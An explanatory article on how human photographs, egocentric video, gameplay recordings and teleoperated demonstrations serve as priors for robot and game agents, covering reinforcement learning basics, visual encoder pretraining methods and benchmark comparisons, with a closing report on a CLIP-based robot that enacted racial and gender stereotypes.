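# Human data as a prior for embodied agents: what images and demonstrations teach before training begins

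## What a prior is and why an agent is given one

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot arm or a video game character. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries something, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Learning this way from scratch is slow, and on a physical machine every failed attempt takes time and may break something. Researchers therefore give agents knowledge beforehand, much of it from recordings of people: photographs, video from wearable cameras, recorded computer games, and demonstrations in which a person steers the robot.

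### The learning loop

A household robot with one arm has to open a kitchen drawer. Several times a second, it receives an observation, made up of a camera image and its joint angles, and carries out an action, such as moving its gripper two centimetres forward. The robot's policy, usually written $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on the observation. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose parameters $\theta$, a long list of numbers, determine its behaviour. The designers also choose a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 when the drawer opens and 0 at every other moment.

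A reward that comes only at the end gives no direct guidance about the moments before it. Reinforcement learning fills this gap with an estimate of value. Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, define the value of a starting state as the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

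Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for opening a drawer counts as 0.37 at the start if the drawer opens after 100 steps, and 0.13 if it opens after 200. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the discounted reward that will follow each action, so the robot can choose a promising reach over a useless one long before the drawer moves.

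But the critic has nothing to learn from until the robot has opened the drawer at least once. To do that, the robot must explore by trying actions that its current policy does not favour. Suppose that opening the drawer takes ten correct decisions in a row, and that the robot picks at random from five options each time. Its chance of success on one attempt is $(1/5)^{10}$, or one in 9,765,625. At 20 seconds per attempt, including resetting the scene, the first success would take about six years on average. Every attempt before that returns the same reward of zero, so the robot gets no information about which actions to try next.

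Now suppose the robot already has something that raises its chance of choosing correctly at each decision from one in five to one in two. This improvement compounds over the ten decisions, so the chance per attempt becomes $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024, and the expected wait drops to under six hours. If the chance at each decision is four in five, the wait drops to about three minutes.

Errors compound too. Suppose this drawer has a push latch, so the robot must press the front before it can pull. If earlier data have made the robot almost certain that drawers just need pulling, it may press only once in a thousand tries. Even if it has a one-in-two chance of getting each of the other nine choices right, the expected number of attempts rises to 512,000, which would take roughly four months. These figures are invented, and a real drawer is easier to open because many different movements will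 work. But a real robot also has to make hundreds of small decisions rather than the ten in this example.

Exploration can cause damage as well as take time. Mu and Su note that the agent has to gather fresh experience each time its policy changes, because a new policy leads it into new situations. For a robot, that means more reaching, more resets and more chances to hit the cabinet. A reward of 1 for an open drawer doesn't show whether the robot cracked the front panel, so some researchers count such constraint violations separately, in what they call a constrained decision process.

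### What counts as a prior

A prior is any bias in an agent's perception, actions or goals that comes from data gathered before its own learning starts. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability distribution held before seeing new evidence. Roboticists use the word more loosely. Examples include a network that already distinguishes handles from shadows, a policy that tends to reach for handles, and a learned score that is higher for an open drawer than for a shut one.

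Such a prior comes from offline data, which are recordings someone collected earlier, without the learning agent acting in the environment. Mu and Su divide learning from demonstrations into an offline stage, in which the agent has only the recordings, and an online stage, in which it also acts. The agent may keep using the recordings during the online stage, and they are still offline data because the term refers to how they were collected.

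Corrections during training are a different kind of human data from offline demonstrations. In methods descended from the DAgger algorithm, a supervisor watches the robot run its own policy, takes over when it is about to fail, and records the right action for that situation. These corrections cover states that the robot's own mistakes produce and that a competent demonstrator would rarely reach, such as a gripper wedged behind the handle. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes-folding experiments in which further expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while human interventions at the policy's failure points kept improving it. When a system uses both, we can therefore infer little about the offline prior alone from the system's success.

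### How much prior knowledge is worth to a human player

People bring a lifetime of priors to any new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these priors help by removing them. The researchers built a browser game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a hostile pink creature, a key and a door. A player wins by fetching the key and then reaching the door; touching the creature or the spikes, or falling off the bottom, restarts the game. The researchers then made several altered versions. Most changed only the graphics, and a few changed the controls or the direction of gravity, but all kept the same underlying structure and shortest route to the door. A separate group of 120 paid participants played each version without being told the goal.

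| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings swapped (spikes drawn as ice cream, for example) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
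| As the textured version, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues removed | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

Rotating the whole game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the playing time to about three minutes. Losing the ability to tell that something is an object hurt players most, followed by losing the rule that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key is for mattered less, although it clearly influenced what people did. Nearly everyone in the original game reached the key before the door, compared with 42 of 120 when both were plain blocks. In the hardest version, many participants gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing, so 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

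Deaths are the closest thing in the game to dangerous mistakes, and they rise twelvefold from the easiest version to the hardest. But average deaths divided by average minutes stays between about 1.7 and 2.6 per minute across versions, with the original at 1.8 and the hardest at 2. By this rough measure, the players' knowledge reduced deaths mainly by helping them reach the door sooner, and didn't make each minute of play much safer. For a robot, it matters whether a prior lowers the total number of accidents or the rate at which they happen.

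Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a built-in bonus for curiosity. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the meaningful ones removed, while the agent needed about 4 million for either version. On small versions of the masked games, hiding meanings, objects or affordances (what a surface lets you do) made no significant difference to the agent, so the redrawn games were not simply harder to see. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the steps the agent needed. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image in similar ways, a bias that comes from the architecture rather than from human data. The averages cover only training runs that succeeded, and the full game was too hard for the agents of the time.

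The study therefore shows how much of a task's ease comes from what the player already knows. It cannot show that a dataset would give a machine the same knowledge, because the players acquired those priors through lifetimes of physical experience with objects, and the ranking comes from a single two-dimensional game. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) later applied the idea to a machine, using an agent that relearns from its stored experience while a vision-language model (a network trained on images together with text) picks out which stored moments matter. The researchers redrew only the frames given to this model, for instance by showing keys as lava or everything as abstract patterns. The agent's own view and the task stayed the same, yet learning slowed and final success fell. A machine that uses knowledge from human images can evidently come to depend on familiar meanings, much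 as people do.

That dependence can also hurt human players. The last game Dubey and colleagues tested was very simple, with a robot, a princess and some empty space containing hidden rewards. Thirty human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Three roles for a prior in later learning

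Once the robot starts to act for itself, its designers have to decide how its earlier knowledge may affect later learning. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prior can do this through exactly three channels, and gives each a formula with one number for how heavily the learner relies on it. In these formulas, $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in the real environment.

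The prior can be a starting point:

$$\theta_0=\mu\,\theta_{\text{prior}}+(1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{rand}},\qquad \mu\in[0,1]$$

The drawer robot begins with random parameters when $\mu=0$, and with parameters learned from, say, fifty recorded drawer openings when $\mu=1$, so that its first reach heads for the handle. Ma and colleagues use the formula as shorthand for a choice between loading the earlier network and not loading it, although it is written as a blend. Nothing in this role keeps the parameters close to their starting values during training, so a few hundred bad updates could erase the learned reach.

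A prior can also act as a reference that the learner pays a penalty for leaving:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{ref}}(\theta),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The term $L_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the prior one. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)}$$

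The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy gives more probability to actions that were unlikely under the old one. If the old policy gave an action zero probability and the new policy gives it any, the divergence is infinite.

The push latch shows what $\lambda$ does. In a simplified version with one decision, pushing earns a reward of 1, pulling earns nothing, and the policy learned from human recordings pulls 98% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, the policy that scores best under the formula pushes 99.8% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the best-scoring policy pushes only about 5% of the time, so the drawer stays shut on about 19 tries out of 20 even though the robot has fully optimized the objective. For an ordinary drawer, the same strong penalty would help by keeping the arm close to movements that a person has already tried.

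Or the prior can serve as an auxiliary source of experience, next to what the robot gathers itself:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\bigl[\beta\,J_{\text{prior}}(\theta)+(1-\beta)\,J(\theta)\bigr],\qquad 0\le\beta\le 1$$

$J(\theta)$ is still the expected reward in the kitchen where the robot works, and $J_{\text{prior}}(\theta)$ is the same policy's expected reward in the world as the earlier material depicts it. That material may be stored recordings, a learned simulator or a learned reward. When $\beta$ is one half, the robot learns equally from its own attempts and from, for example, old recordings of other people's drawers. Ma and colleagues describe auxiliary sources as adding evidence without changing the goal, but their formula blends two objectives. If none of the recorded drawers has a latch, the best policy for the blend may not be the best one for this kitchen.

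The algorithm determines which role a prior plays. A single system can use the same fifty recordings to train the starting network, define the reference policy and provide extra experience in memory. Ma and colleagues call every such prior a "bounded commitment", meaning that the learner has to rely on it without knowing where it stops being valid. They report that the same setting helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

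### What human recordings contain

A prior can only hold what its recordings captured, or what someone can reconstruct from them.

| Type of data | What it records | Actions | Forces and touch | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Objects and their layout at one instant | None | None | A still image shows no outcome |
| Egocentric video | Hands, objects, order of steps | No robot commands; software can estimate hand motion | Only if the wearer has extra sensors | A few datasets label errors |
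| Gameplay recordings | Screen images before and after each input | Exact keyboard and mouse inputs | None from a physical body | In the raw play, unless filtering removes them |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | Robot cameras, joint positions, result | Exact, and executable on the same robot | Some datasets | Rare; most collections favour successes |

Egocentric video comes from a camera on the head or chest of the person who acts, and it includes many close-range views of drawers being opened. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, point out that this video contains no robot commands and that images alone cannot fully determine the forces involved. A stiff drawer and a loose one, for example, can look much the same on video. The person in the recording and the robot in training also differ in body, camera and motion, which is called the embodiment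 gap. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes the bodily differences as ones of shape, the number of independent joint movements and how surfaces behave on contact. Even a perfectly understood human grasp does not convert cleanly into commands for a two-fingered gripper.

Gameplay avoids the missing-action problem because the computer logs every key press along with its effect on the screen. The game-playing agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) was trained mainly on video frames paired with keyboard and mouse inputs and with descriptions in ordinary language. It is less clear whether such data helps a robot arm. In *D2E*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained on 259 hours of human demonstrations on desktop computers and over 1,000 hours of gameplay whose actions a model had guessed. They report 96.6% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026)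 make a more direct comparison in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*. They trained an existing robot model further on 223 hours of play from 20 games, then gave the original and game-trained versions the same robot training. Success on LIBERO was 85.9% without the game data and 90.55% with it. However, the game-trained version also had more training overall, and the researchers say that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the game data.

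In a teleoperated demonstration, a person controls the robot directly, so the robot can repeat the recorded actions. Each hour of data requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Even these recordings often lack touch data, although Ye and colleagues list a growing number of datasets with force or tactile readings. They also describe a strong bias towards success, because collectors frequently discard failed attempts or give them only a coarse label. A policy trained on such data gets many examples of drawers opening but hardly any of near misses, so it has little basis for recognising a near miss.

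### From recordings to a working policy

Most current systems take in these data in two stages. Pretraining uses a large, mixed collection to build general abilities, and post-training then adapts the result to a particular robot with a smaller set of that robot's data. The difference in size can be large. Ye and colleagues report that Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a 2026 model, used more than 100,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers for pretraining and about 10,000 hours of data from several kinds of robot for post-training.

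The visual encoder is the network that first processes the camera image, turning it into the list of numbers a policy uses as input. Photographs and video without action labels are enough to train an encoder, because learning what a handle looks like doesn't require knowing what the hand was commanded to do. Larger designs build on the encoder. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a pretrained vision-language model and outputs robot actions, so it can turn the instruction "open the top drawer" into arm movement. A world-action model (WAM) predicts future video together with actions, so it generates both a picture of the drawer sliding out and the motion that would produce it. No one has settled which mixture of recordings works best for either design. Ye and colleagues find few experiments that isolate the contribution of each source, and they note that some models pretrained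 on robot data alone also perform strongly.

The usual reason for wanting a broad mixture of training data is that kitchens differ. Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution when its objects, scenes, lighting or tasks differ from those in the training data. A new handle in evening light is a mild case. A drawer with a push latch is harder, because it looks like any other drawer but the habit the agent learned from the recordings is wrong for it.

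## Visual features learned from human images and video

An image from the drawer robot's camera contains 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. To open the drawer, the policy needs only a few facts from them, such as where the handle is and how far the drawer has moved. A robot that learns from rewards or from a few dozen demonstrations sees too few kitchens to learn to track the handle and ignore the wallpaper. Researchers therefore first train the visual encoder on photographs and video that people mostly took for other purposes, then attach a policy to it.

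### From pictures to a policy

Researchers call the encoder's output features, and a typical encoder produces 768 of them per image. If $\phi$ stands for the encoder's parameters, $I_t$ for the image and $p_t$ for the robot's joint positions, the features $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ are:

$$z_t=f_\phi(I_t),\qquad a_t=\pi_\theta(z_t,p_t)$$

During pretraining, the encoder feeds a temporary output layer that predicts something about the image. Engineers then discard that layer, keep the encoder, and train the policy on robot data. In many of the experiments below, they use behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to match a demonstrator's actions. Training on robot data changes only $\theta$ if the encoder is frozen, and changes $\phi$ as well if the encoder is fine-tuned.

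Freezing the encoder lets one network serve every task and prevents a large network from overfitting to 80 demonstrations. But no policy can recover visual information that a frozen encoder discards. For example, pressing a push latch moves the drawer front by a few millimetres. If the features are the same before and after, the robot can't use them to tell whether it has pressed hard enough.

Evidence is mixed on whether freezing or fine-tuning the pretrained encoder works better. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022) describes reinforcement learning runs in simulation that became unstable when the encoder was trained along with the policy, while freezing it kept the features intact and sped up learning. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning by behaviour cloning lowered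 success in simulation, and others in which fine-tuning during large-scale reinforcement learning improved indoor navigation considerably. One plausible reason is that a few dozen demonstrations can easily distort a large encoder, whereas millions of steps of experience can teach it something new.

### Learning from labels

The oldest recipe uses photographs that people have sorted into categories. ImageNet, the standard collection, has about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. For an image $I$ with the correct label $y$, the encoder and its temporary layer output a probability for every category, and training minimises

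$$L_{\text{label}}=-\log p_\phi(y\mid I)$$

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Only features that help tell categories apart lower the loss. A chest of drawers keeps its label whether the top drawer is open or shut, so this objective doesn't train the encoder to record the drawer's position, which is the information the drawer robot most needs. Some of that information survives anyway, because the network has to process shapes and edges to predict the label.

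In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) took networks trained on 4 million images of indoor scenes for 20 different vision tasks, ranging from removing noise to estimating distances and recognising objects. They froze each network and used reinforcement learning to train a navigating agent on its features, inside simulated copies of real buildings. The agent had to find a wooden crate, explore as much floor as possible, or reach given coordinates without hitting anything.

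They tested the agents in buildings that the agents had never entered. For the crate task, the training space covered 40 square metres and the test space 416. To judge how much vision contributed, they compared each agent's reward $r$ with that of a blind agent, whose camera always showed the same picture:

$$\text{relative reward}=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\text{blind}}-r_{\min}}$$

An agent that scores 1 gains nothing from vision. Agents that learned visual features from scratch did well in the training building but rarely beat the blind agent in the test building, which suggests that they had memorised the training building. Performance dropped much less in the test building for agents with the best pretrained features, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings to favour the agents without them.

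The choice of feature also changed how the agents behaved, and no single feature was best for both reaching the crate and exploring. An agent with object-recognition features went to the crate efficiently but failed to cover the whole space when its job was to explore. An agent with distance features covered nearly all of the space but tended not to notice the crate until it was very close.

In a second simulator, the advantage of pretrained features disappeared once the researchers varied the wall textures during training so that they resembled those in the test. A visual prior may therefore substitute for variety that the agent's own training lacks. It is unclear whether better features also made the agents safer. Collisions reduced the agent's reward in the coordinate task, but the published comparison gives only total reward, so agents with better features may have hit fewer walls or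 just got closer to the goal.

### Filling in hidden patches

Most video has no labels, and adding them is expensive. Masked reconstruction trains a network without labels by hiding part of an image and having the network restore it. *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used this method to train an encoder called MVP on 4.5 million images. About 2.6 million were frames from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of egocentric video from nine countries. Most of the rest came from ImageNet, and 700,000 showed hands handling objects.

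Training begins by cutting the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a standard image gives 196. The program hides 75% of them at random, so the encoder sees 49 and has to help a smaller network, the decoder, fill in the other 147. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_m$ the true pixels of one patch and $\hat{x}_m$ the decoder's guess, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x_m-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

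To restore the missing half of a drawer handle, the network has to learn that handles are usually symmetrical and that edges continue behind a gap. Features learned this way tend to keep information about position and layout that training on labels discards. But the loss weights all patches equally, so a handle that fills two of the 196 patches accounts for about 1% of the loss if the errors are even, while a patterned wall behind the cabinet may account for half.

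A still frame also doesn't show what moves. Wang and colleagues describe one extension, MotionMAE, that also trains the network to predict how neighbouring frames differ. Majumdar and colleagues kept to single frames but used a larger dataset. They trained their encoder, VC-1, on ImageNet and over 4,000 hours of egocentric video from seven sources.

### Comparing moments in time

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) argued in *R3M* that features for manipulation should capture how a scene changes, pick out the things that matter for a task, and leave out everything else, including backgrounds. They trained R3M on Ego4D clips with one loss term for each aim.

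The first term is a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of images together in feature space and pushes others apart. The program draws three frames from a clip in time order, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and one frame from a different clip. Writing $d$ for the distance between two frames' features, the loss for one such draw is

$$L_{\text{time}}=-\log\frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{e^{-d_{ij}}+e^{-d_{ik}}+e^{-d_{i,\text{other}}}}$$

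Suppose a hand touches the handle in frame $i$, the drawer is slightly open in $j$ and fully open in $k$, and the other clip shows someone chopping onions. An untrained encoder might place frame $i$ at distances of 2 from $j$, 1 from $k$ and 2 from the other clip. The fraction is then $0.135/(0.135+0.368+0.135)=0.21$, and the loss is 1.55. After training, the distances might be 0.5, 2 and 4. The fraction rises to $0.607/(0.607+0.135+0.018)=0.80$, and the loss falls to 0.23.

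Suppose an encoder's features depend on the kitchen wallpaper but not on the drawer. It maps all three drawer frames to the same point and puts the onions at distance 4. Its loss is 0.70 and can't fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69, because $j$ and $k$ have the same features. To reduce the loss further, the features must encode something that changes during the clip. That could be the drawer, but with a head-mounted camera it could also be the wearer turning round.

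The second term uses the written description that comes with each clip. A small network $G$ takes the features of the first frame, the features of a later frame and the description $l$, and scores how well the change between the frames completes what the description says:

$$L_{\text{lang}}=-\log\frac{e^{G(z_0,z_j,l)}}{e^{G(z_0,z_j,l)}+e^{G(z_0,z_i,l)}+e^{G(z'_0,z'_j,l)}}$$

The score should be higher for a late frame $j$ than for an earlier frame $i$, and higher than for frames $z'$ from a clip that the description doesn't fit. If the text mentions a drawer, features that track the drawer make it easier to score the frames correctly. The final term penalises large feature values, which keeps most entries near zero and leaves a policy trained on few demonstrations with fewer irrelevant values to overfit to. When Nair and colleagues removed the language term, average success on their simulated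 tasks fell from 62.4% to 53.2%. Removing the penalty instead lowered it to 59.4%.

### What the person behind the camera adds

People point cameras at what interests them, and that choice also shapes the features a model learns. Nair and colleagues note that an ImageNet photograph tends to show one particular object, with nobody using it. Egocentric video shows hands, objects at arm's length, and often the moment just before contact. A robot with a camera fixed across the room gets neither kind of image.

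Radosavovic and colleagues found that MVP worked significantly better with a camera on the robot's wrist than with one on the table. The wrist view may help because it resembles human footage, or because it is closer and less obstructed.

### Early claims and objections

The first results looked strong. Nair and colleagues tested R3M on 12 simulated tasks with small sets of demonstrations. Its average success rate was more than 20 percentage points above learning from scratch and more than 10 above CLIP, an encoder trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. In a real student apartment, with 20 demonstrations per task, a robot using R3M succeeded in 56% of trials and one using CLIP in 24%. When closing a drawer, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with R3M and 70% with CLIP, a difference of one trial out of ten.

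Radosavovic and colleagues ran 981 trials on a real arm and found that MVP matched CLIP's performance with half as many demonstrations. When the robot had to pick up fruit, MVP with a medium-sized network succeeded in 15 of 16 trials (93.8%) and R3M in 5 of 16 (31.3%). Nair and colleagues had found the reverse in a simulated kitchen, where R3M's success rate was 53.1% and MVP's was 27.0%. Each team's own encoder performed better in that team's tests, which differed in robot, camera and policy.

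Majumdar and colleagues tried to settle such comparisons by testing every encoder on the same 17 simulated tasks from seven benchmarks. They froze the pretrained encoders and trained a large network from scratch for comparison. The table gives success rates or scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Policy learns by | From scratch | R3M | MVP (large) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit (robot hand) | Imitation | 44.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 47.3 |
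| MetaWorld (tabletop arm) | Imitation | 49.9 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.5 |
| DMControl (mostly simple bodies moving) | Imitation | 43.5 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 55.5 |
| TriFinger (three-fingered hand) | Imitation | 56.1 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 62.0 |
| ObjectNav (find a named object) | Imitation | 28.5 | 22.7 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| ImageNav (find where a photo was taken) | Reinforcement | 62.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 52.2 |
| Mobile Pick (drive up and grasp) | Reinforcement | 47.6 | 33.2 | 65.4 | 49.8 |
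| Mean | | 47.4 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 57.0 |

R3M ranked first on three benchmarks but did worse than learning from scratch on all three that involve moving through a building. On ImageNav, it also did worse than a frozen encoder with random parameters, which scored 42.1. A likely reason is that R3M's training discourages it from recording backgrounds, which a robot needs to find a particular room. VIP, an encoder whose training also yields a reward signal, averaged 52.3.

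VC-1 beat the best earlier encoder by 1.2 points on average, but again not on every benchmark. More video helped on average but not on every task. For Mobile Pick, the best training set was a subset limited to manipulation. Adapting VC-1 to each domain produced larger gains, and the adapted encoder matched or beat the best known results on all the benchmarks.

The comparison with training from scratch depends heavily on which network is trained. The baseline in the table is a large transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* that a small convolutional network could do much better. Trained from scratch on randomly altered copies of the robot's images, it was competitive with frozen MVP, R3M and an ImageNet-based encoder, both in simulation and on a real robot. They attributed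 the frozen encoders' lack of a clear advantage to the difference between the pretraining images and the robot's own view, and found that fine-tuning reduced the problem.

*An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (Dasari, Srirama and colleagues, 2023) compared pretraining datasets and found that ImageNet and two older video collections, Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands, performed surprisingly well against newer ones, and that the kind of images mattered more than their number. These findings raise a narrower objection than that of Hansen and colleagues. All three collections consist of pictures that people took, and two of them show people in action, so the result weakens the claim that large egocentric datasets are especially valuable, but not the case for pretraining.

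### Asking the encoder about hands

Egocentric video should have an advantage because it shows a hand doing roughly what the gripper has to do. In *HRP* (human affordances for robotic pretraining), Srirama, Dasari and colleagues suggested that the usual objectives fail to extract that information.

Their program took 150,000 Ego4D clips and used existing detection software to find the frame where a hand first touches an object. From there it worked backwards to label earlier frames with the future contact points $c$, the wrist position about 30 frames later $h$, and a box around the object about to be used $b$. The encoder then had to predict all three from the current frame alone:

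$$L_{\text{HRP}}=\lambda_c\lVert c-\hat{c}\rVert_2+\lambda_h\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2+\lambda_b\lVert b-\hat{b}\rVert_2$$

The program skips any term whose label is missing. The researchers updated only the encoder's normalisation layers, whose few parameters rescale signals inside the network, to preserve what the encoder had already learned. Retraining the whole encoder usually gave worse results.

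This step was tested on six existing encoders in more than 3,000 real trials, with each encoder fine-tuned along with its policy. All six improved on the average of three tasks (toasting, pouring and stacking). The version that started from Ego4D reached 73%, and the one from ImageNet reached 64%. When the same clips were labeled with object categories instead, the two encoders reached only 28% and 35%, so extra exposure to human video can't explain the gain. Removing the hand or object term hurt performance, while removing the contact term mattered for only one of the three encoders tested.

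The evidence on unfamiliar scenes is weaker. With a carrot and a bowl added to the stacking task, the Ego4D encoder succeeded in 40% of trials with HRP and 15% without it, but the ImageNet encoder scored 40% either way. The standard errors were 11 to 15 points. Both HRP encoders had stacked the block in at least 70% of trials when the table was clear, so the added objects still lowered their success rates substantially. Srirama (2025) argued in a later thesis, *Learning to Generalize via Human Manipulation Priors*, that ordinary self-supervised training on human video often fails to beat ImageNet features.

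### Agents that plan

Researchers also disagree about how much pre-trained visual features help model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to choose among them. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider et al., 2024) found that frozen features do not necessarily speed up learning or improve performance in unfamiliar conditions. In response, *Pre-Trained Visual Representations Generalize Where It Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones et al., 2025) reported that the features do help when the visual change is severe.

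*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) tested both kinds of agent in five simulated houses. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps to find a particular object, such as a bed. It was then tested in copies of the house with the same floor plan, goal position and starting points but different surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter.

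With everything changed, the success rate of a model-free agent that trained its visual encoder from scratch fell from 93% to 29%. The same learning algorithm fell only to 66% with frozen features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on 142 million images. It fell to 26% with a frozen encoder trained by masked reconstruction, so pretraining alone did not prevent the drop. TD-MPC2, a model-based agent, kept a 54% success rate with its own encoder and 80% with DINOv2's.

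These results favour Jones and colleagues, but the two TD-MPC2 agents also differed in image resolution and in how many frames they received. Srivastava and colleagues list several reasons why Schneider and colleagues might have seen less benefit, including that Schneider's agents already encountered visual variation during training. Sax and colleagues found the same effect in 2018, when varied textures eliminated the advantage of pretrained features.

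New wall, floor and ceiling materials alone lowered average success from 94% to 66%, while clutter alone made no difference. The effect of the new materials varied greatly between houses, and each house had only one new colour scheme. Replacing only the goal object with another of its type barely altered the image as a whole, but it cut the from-scratch agent's success from 94% to 58% because that agent had learned to find one particular bed. Agents with frozen encoders still succeeded at least 82% of the time in this test.

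### Manipulation under visual change

Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison for robot arms in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*. They froze seven encoders and trained policies on top of them by imitation in MetaWorld, in the more crowded scenes of LIBERO, and on a real Franka arm with 50 demonstrations per task. They then added distracting objects, changed textures or, in simulation only, changed the lighting.

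One of the seven encoders, DINOSAUR\*, adds a layer to DINOv2 that divides each image among ten "slots". The slots compete for patches, and ideally one covers the gripper, another the drawer, and another the background. The researchers also trained a version of this layer on robot video instead of photographs. Another design, which cut out objects with segmentation software, never learned to control the arm and is not shown below. The figures are success rates in per cent.

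| Encoder | Pretraining images | MetaWorld: distractors | MetaWorld: textures | MetaWorld: lighting | Real arm: distractors | Real arm: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | Egocentric video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VC-1 | Egocentric video, ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4 | 0 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Theia | ImageNet | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
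| DINOSAUR\* | Everyday photographs | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| DINOSAUR-Rob\* | Robot video | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

R3M had topped MetaWorld in the 2023 comparison, and here too it succeeded more than 60% of the time under familiar conditions, but it failed completely after any of these changes. The ImageNet-trained ResNet was among the best on the real arm until the scene changed, when its average dropped to 12%. Most of the differences between these encoders did not show up in tests under familiar conditions, which are the only kind LIBERO includes. On LIBERO, the slot-based encoders did at least as well as DINOv2 and Theia, while R3M and VC-1 lagged behind.

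The models in the table differ in more than their training data, so their results don't rank the datasets. R3M and VC-1 each gave the policy one summary vector per image, while DINOv2 and Theia gave it 196 local ones. The poor results of R3M and VC-1 may come as much from that compression as from egocentric video. The fairest comparison is between DINOSAUR\* and DINOv2, which share the same base network. Adding slots raised average success on the altered real scenes from 7% to 28%, but it worsened performance with distractors in MetaWorld.

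Crowded scenes are harder because a distractor can end up in the same slot as the target when there are more objects than slots. In MetaWorld, increasing the robot-trained version from 10 slots to 20 raised success with distractors to 60%, but lowered success in ordinary scenes from 76% to about 61%, probably because the extra slots split single objects into parts.

Human photographs helped, but switching to robot video raised the average success rate on the real arm from 28% to 41%. Even the best encoder failed in over half of the altered real scenes. The published success rates also don't distinguish harmless misses from collisions.

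### Social bias from web images

Visual features learned from pictures of people can also carry racial and gender stereotypes. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) audited a published manipulation system built on CLIP. In simulation, they gave the robot blocks with photographs of faces on them and told it to put, for example, "the criminal" or "the doctor" in a box. A portrait doesn't show whether someone is either, so the robot should have picked up nothing. It acted anyway, choosing Black men more often than white men as criminals and women less often than men as doctors.

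This prior comes from pairing pictures with words. CLIP learned from web captions which faces tend to appear with which descriptions, and the robot moved its arm according to those associations. An encoder trained only to restore hidden patches has no such direct link between a face and the word "criminal", though it can still represent some groups of people less well than others if its training images contain fewer of them. A robot with a better grasp would still make the same choice and would carry it out more reliably.

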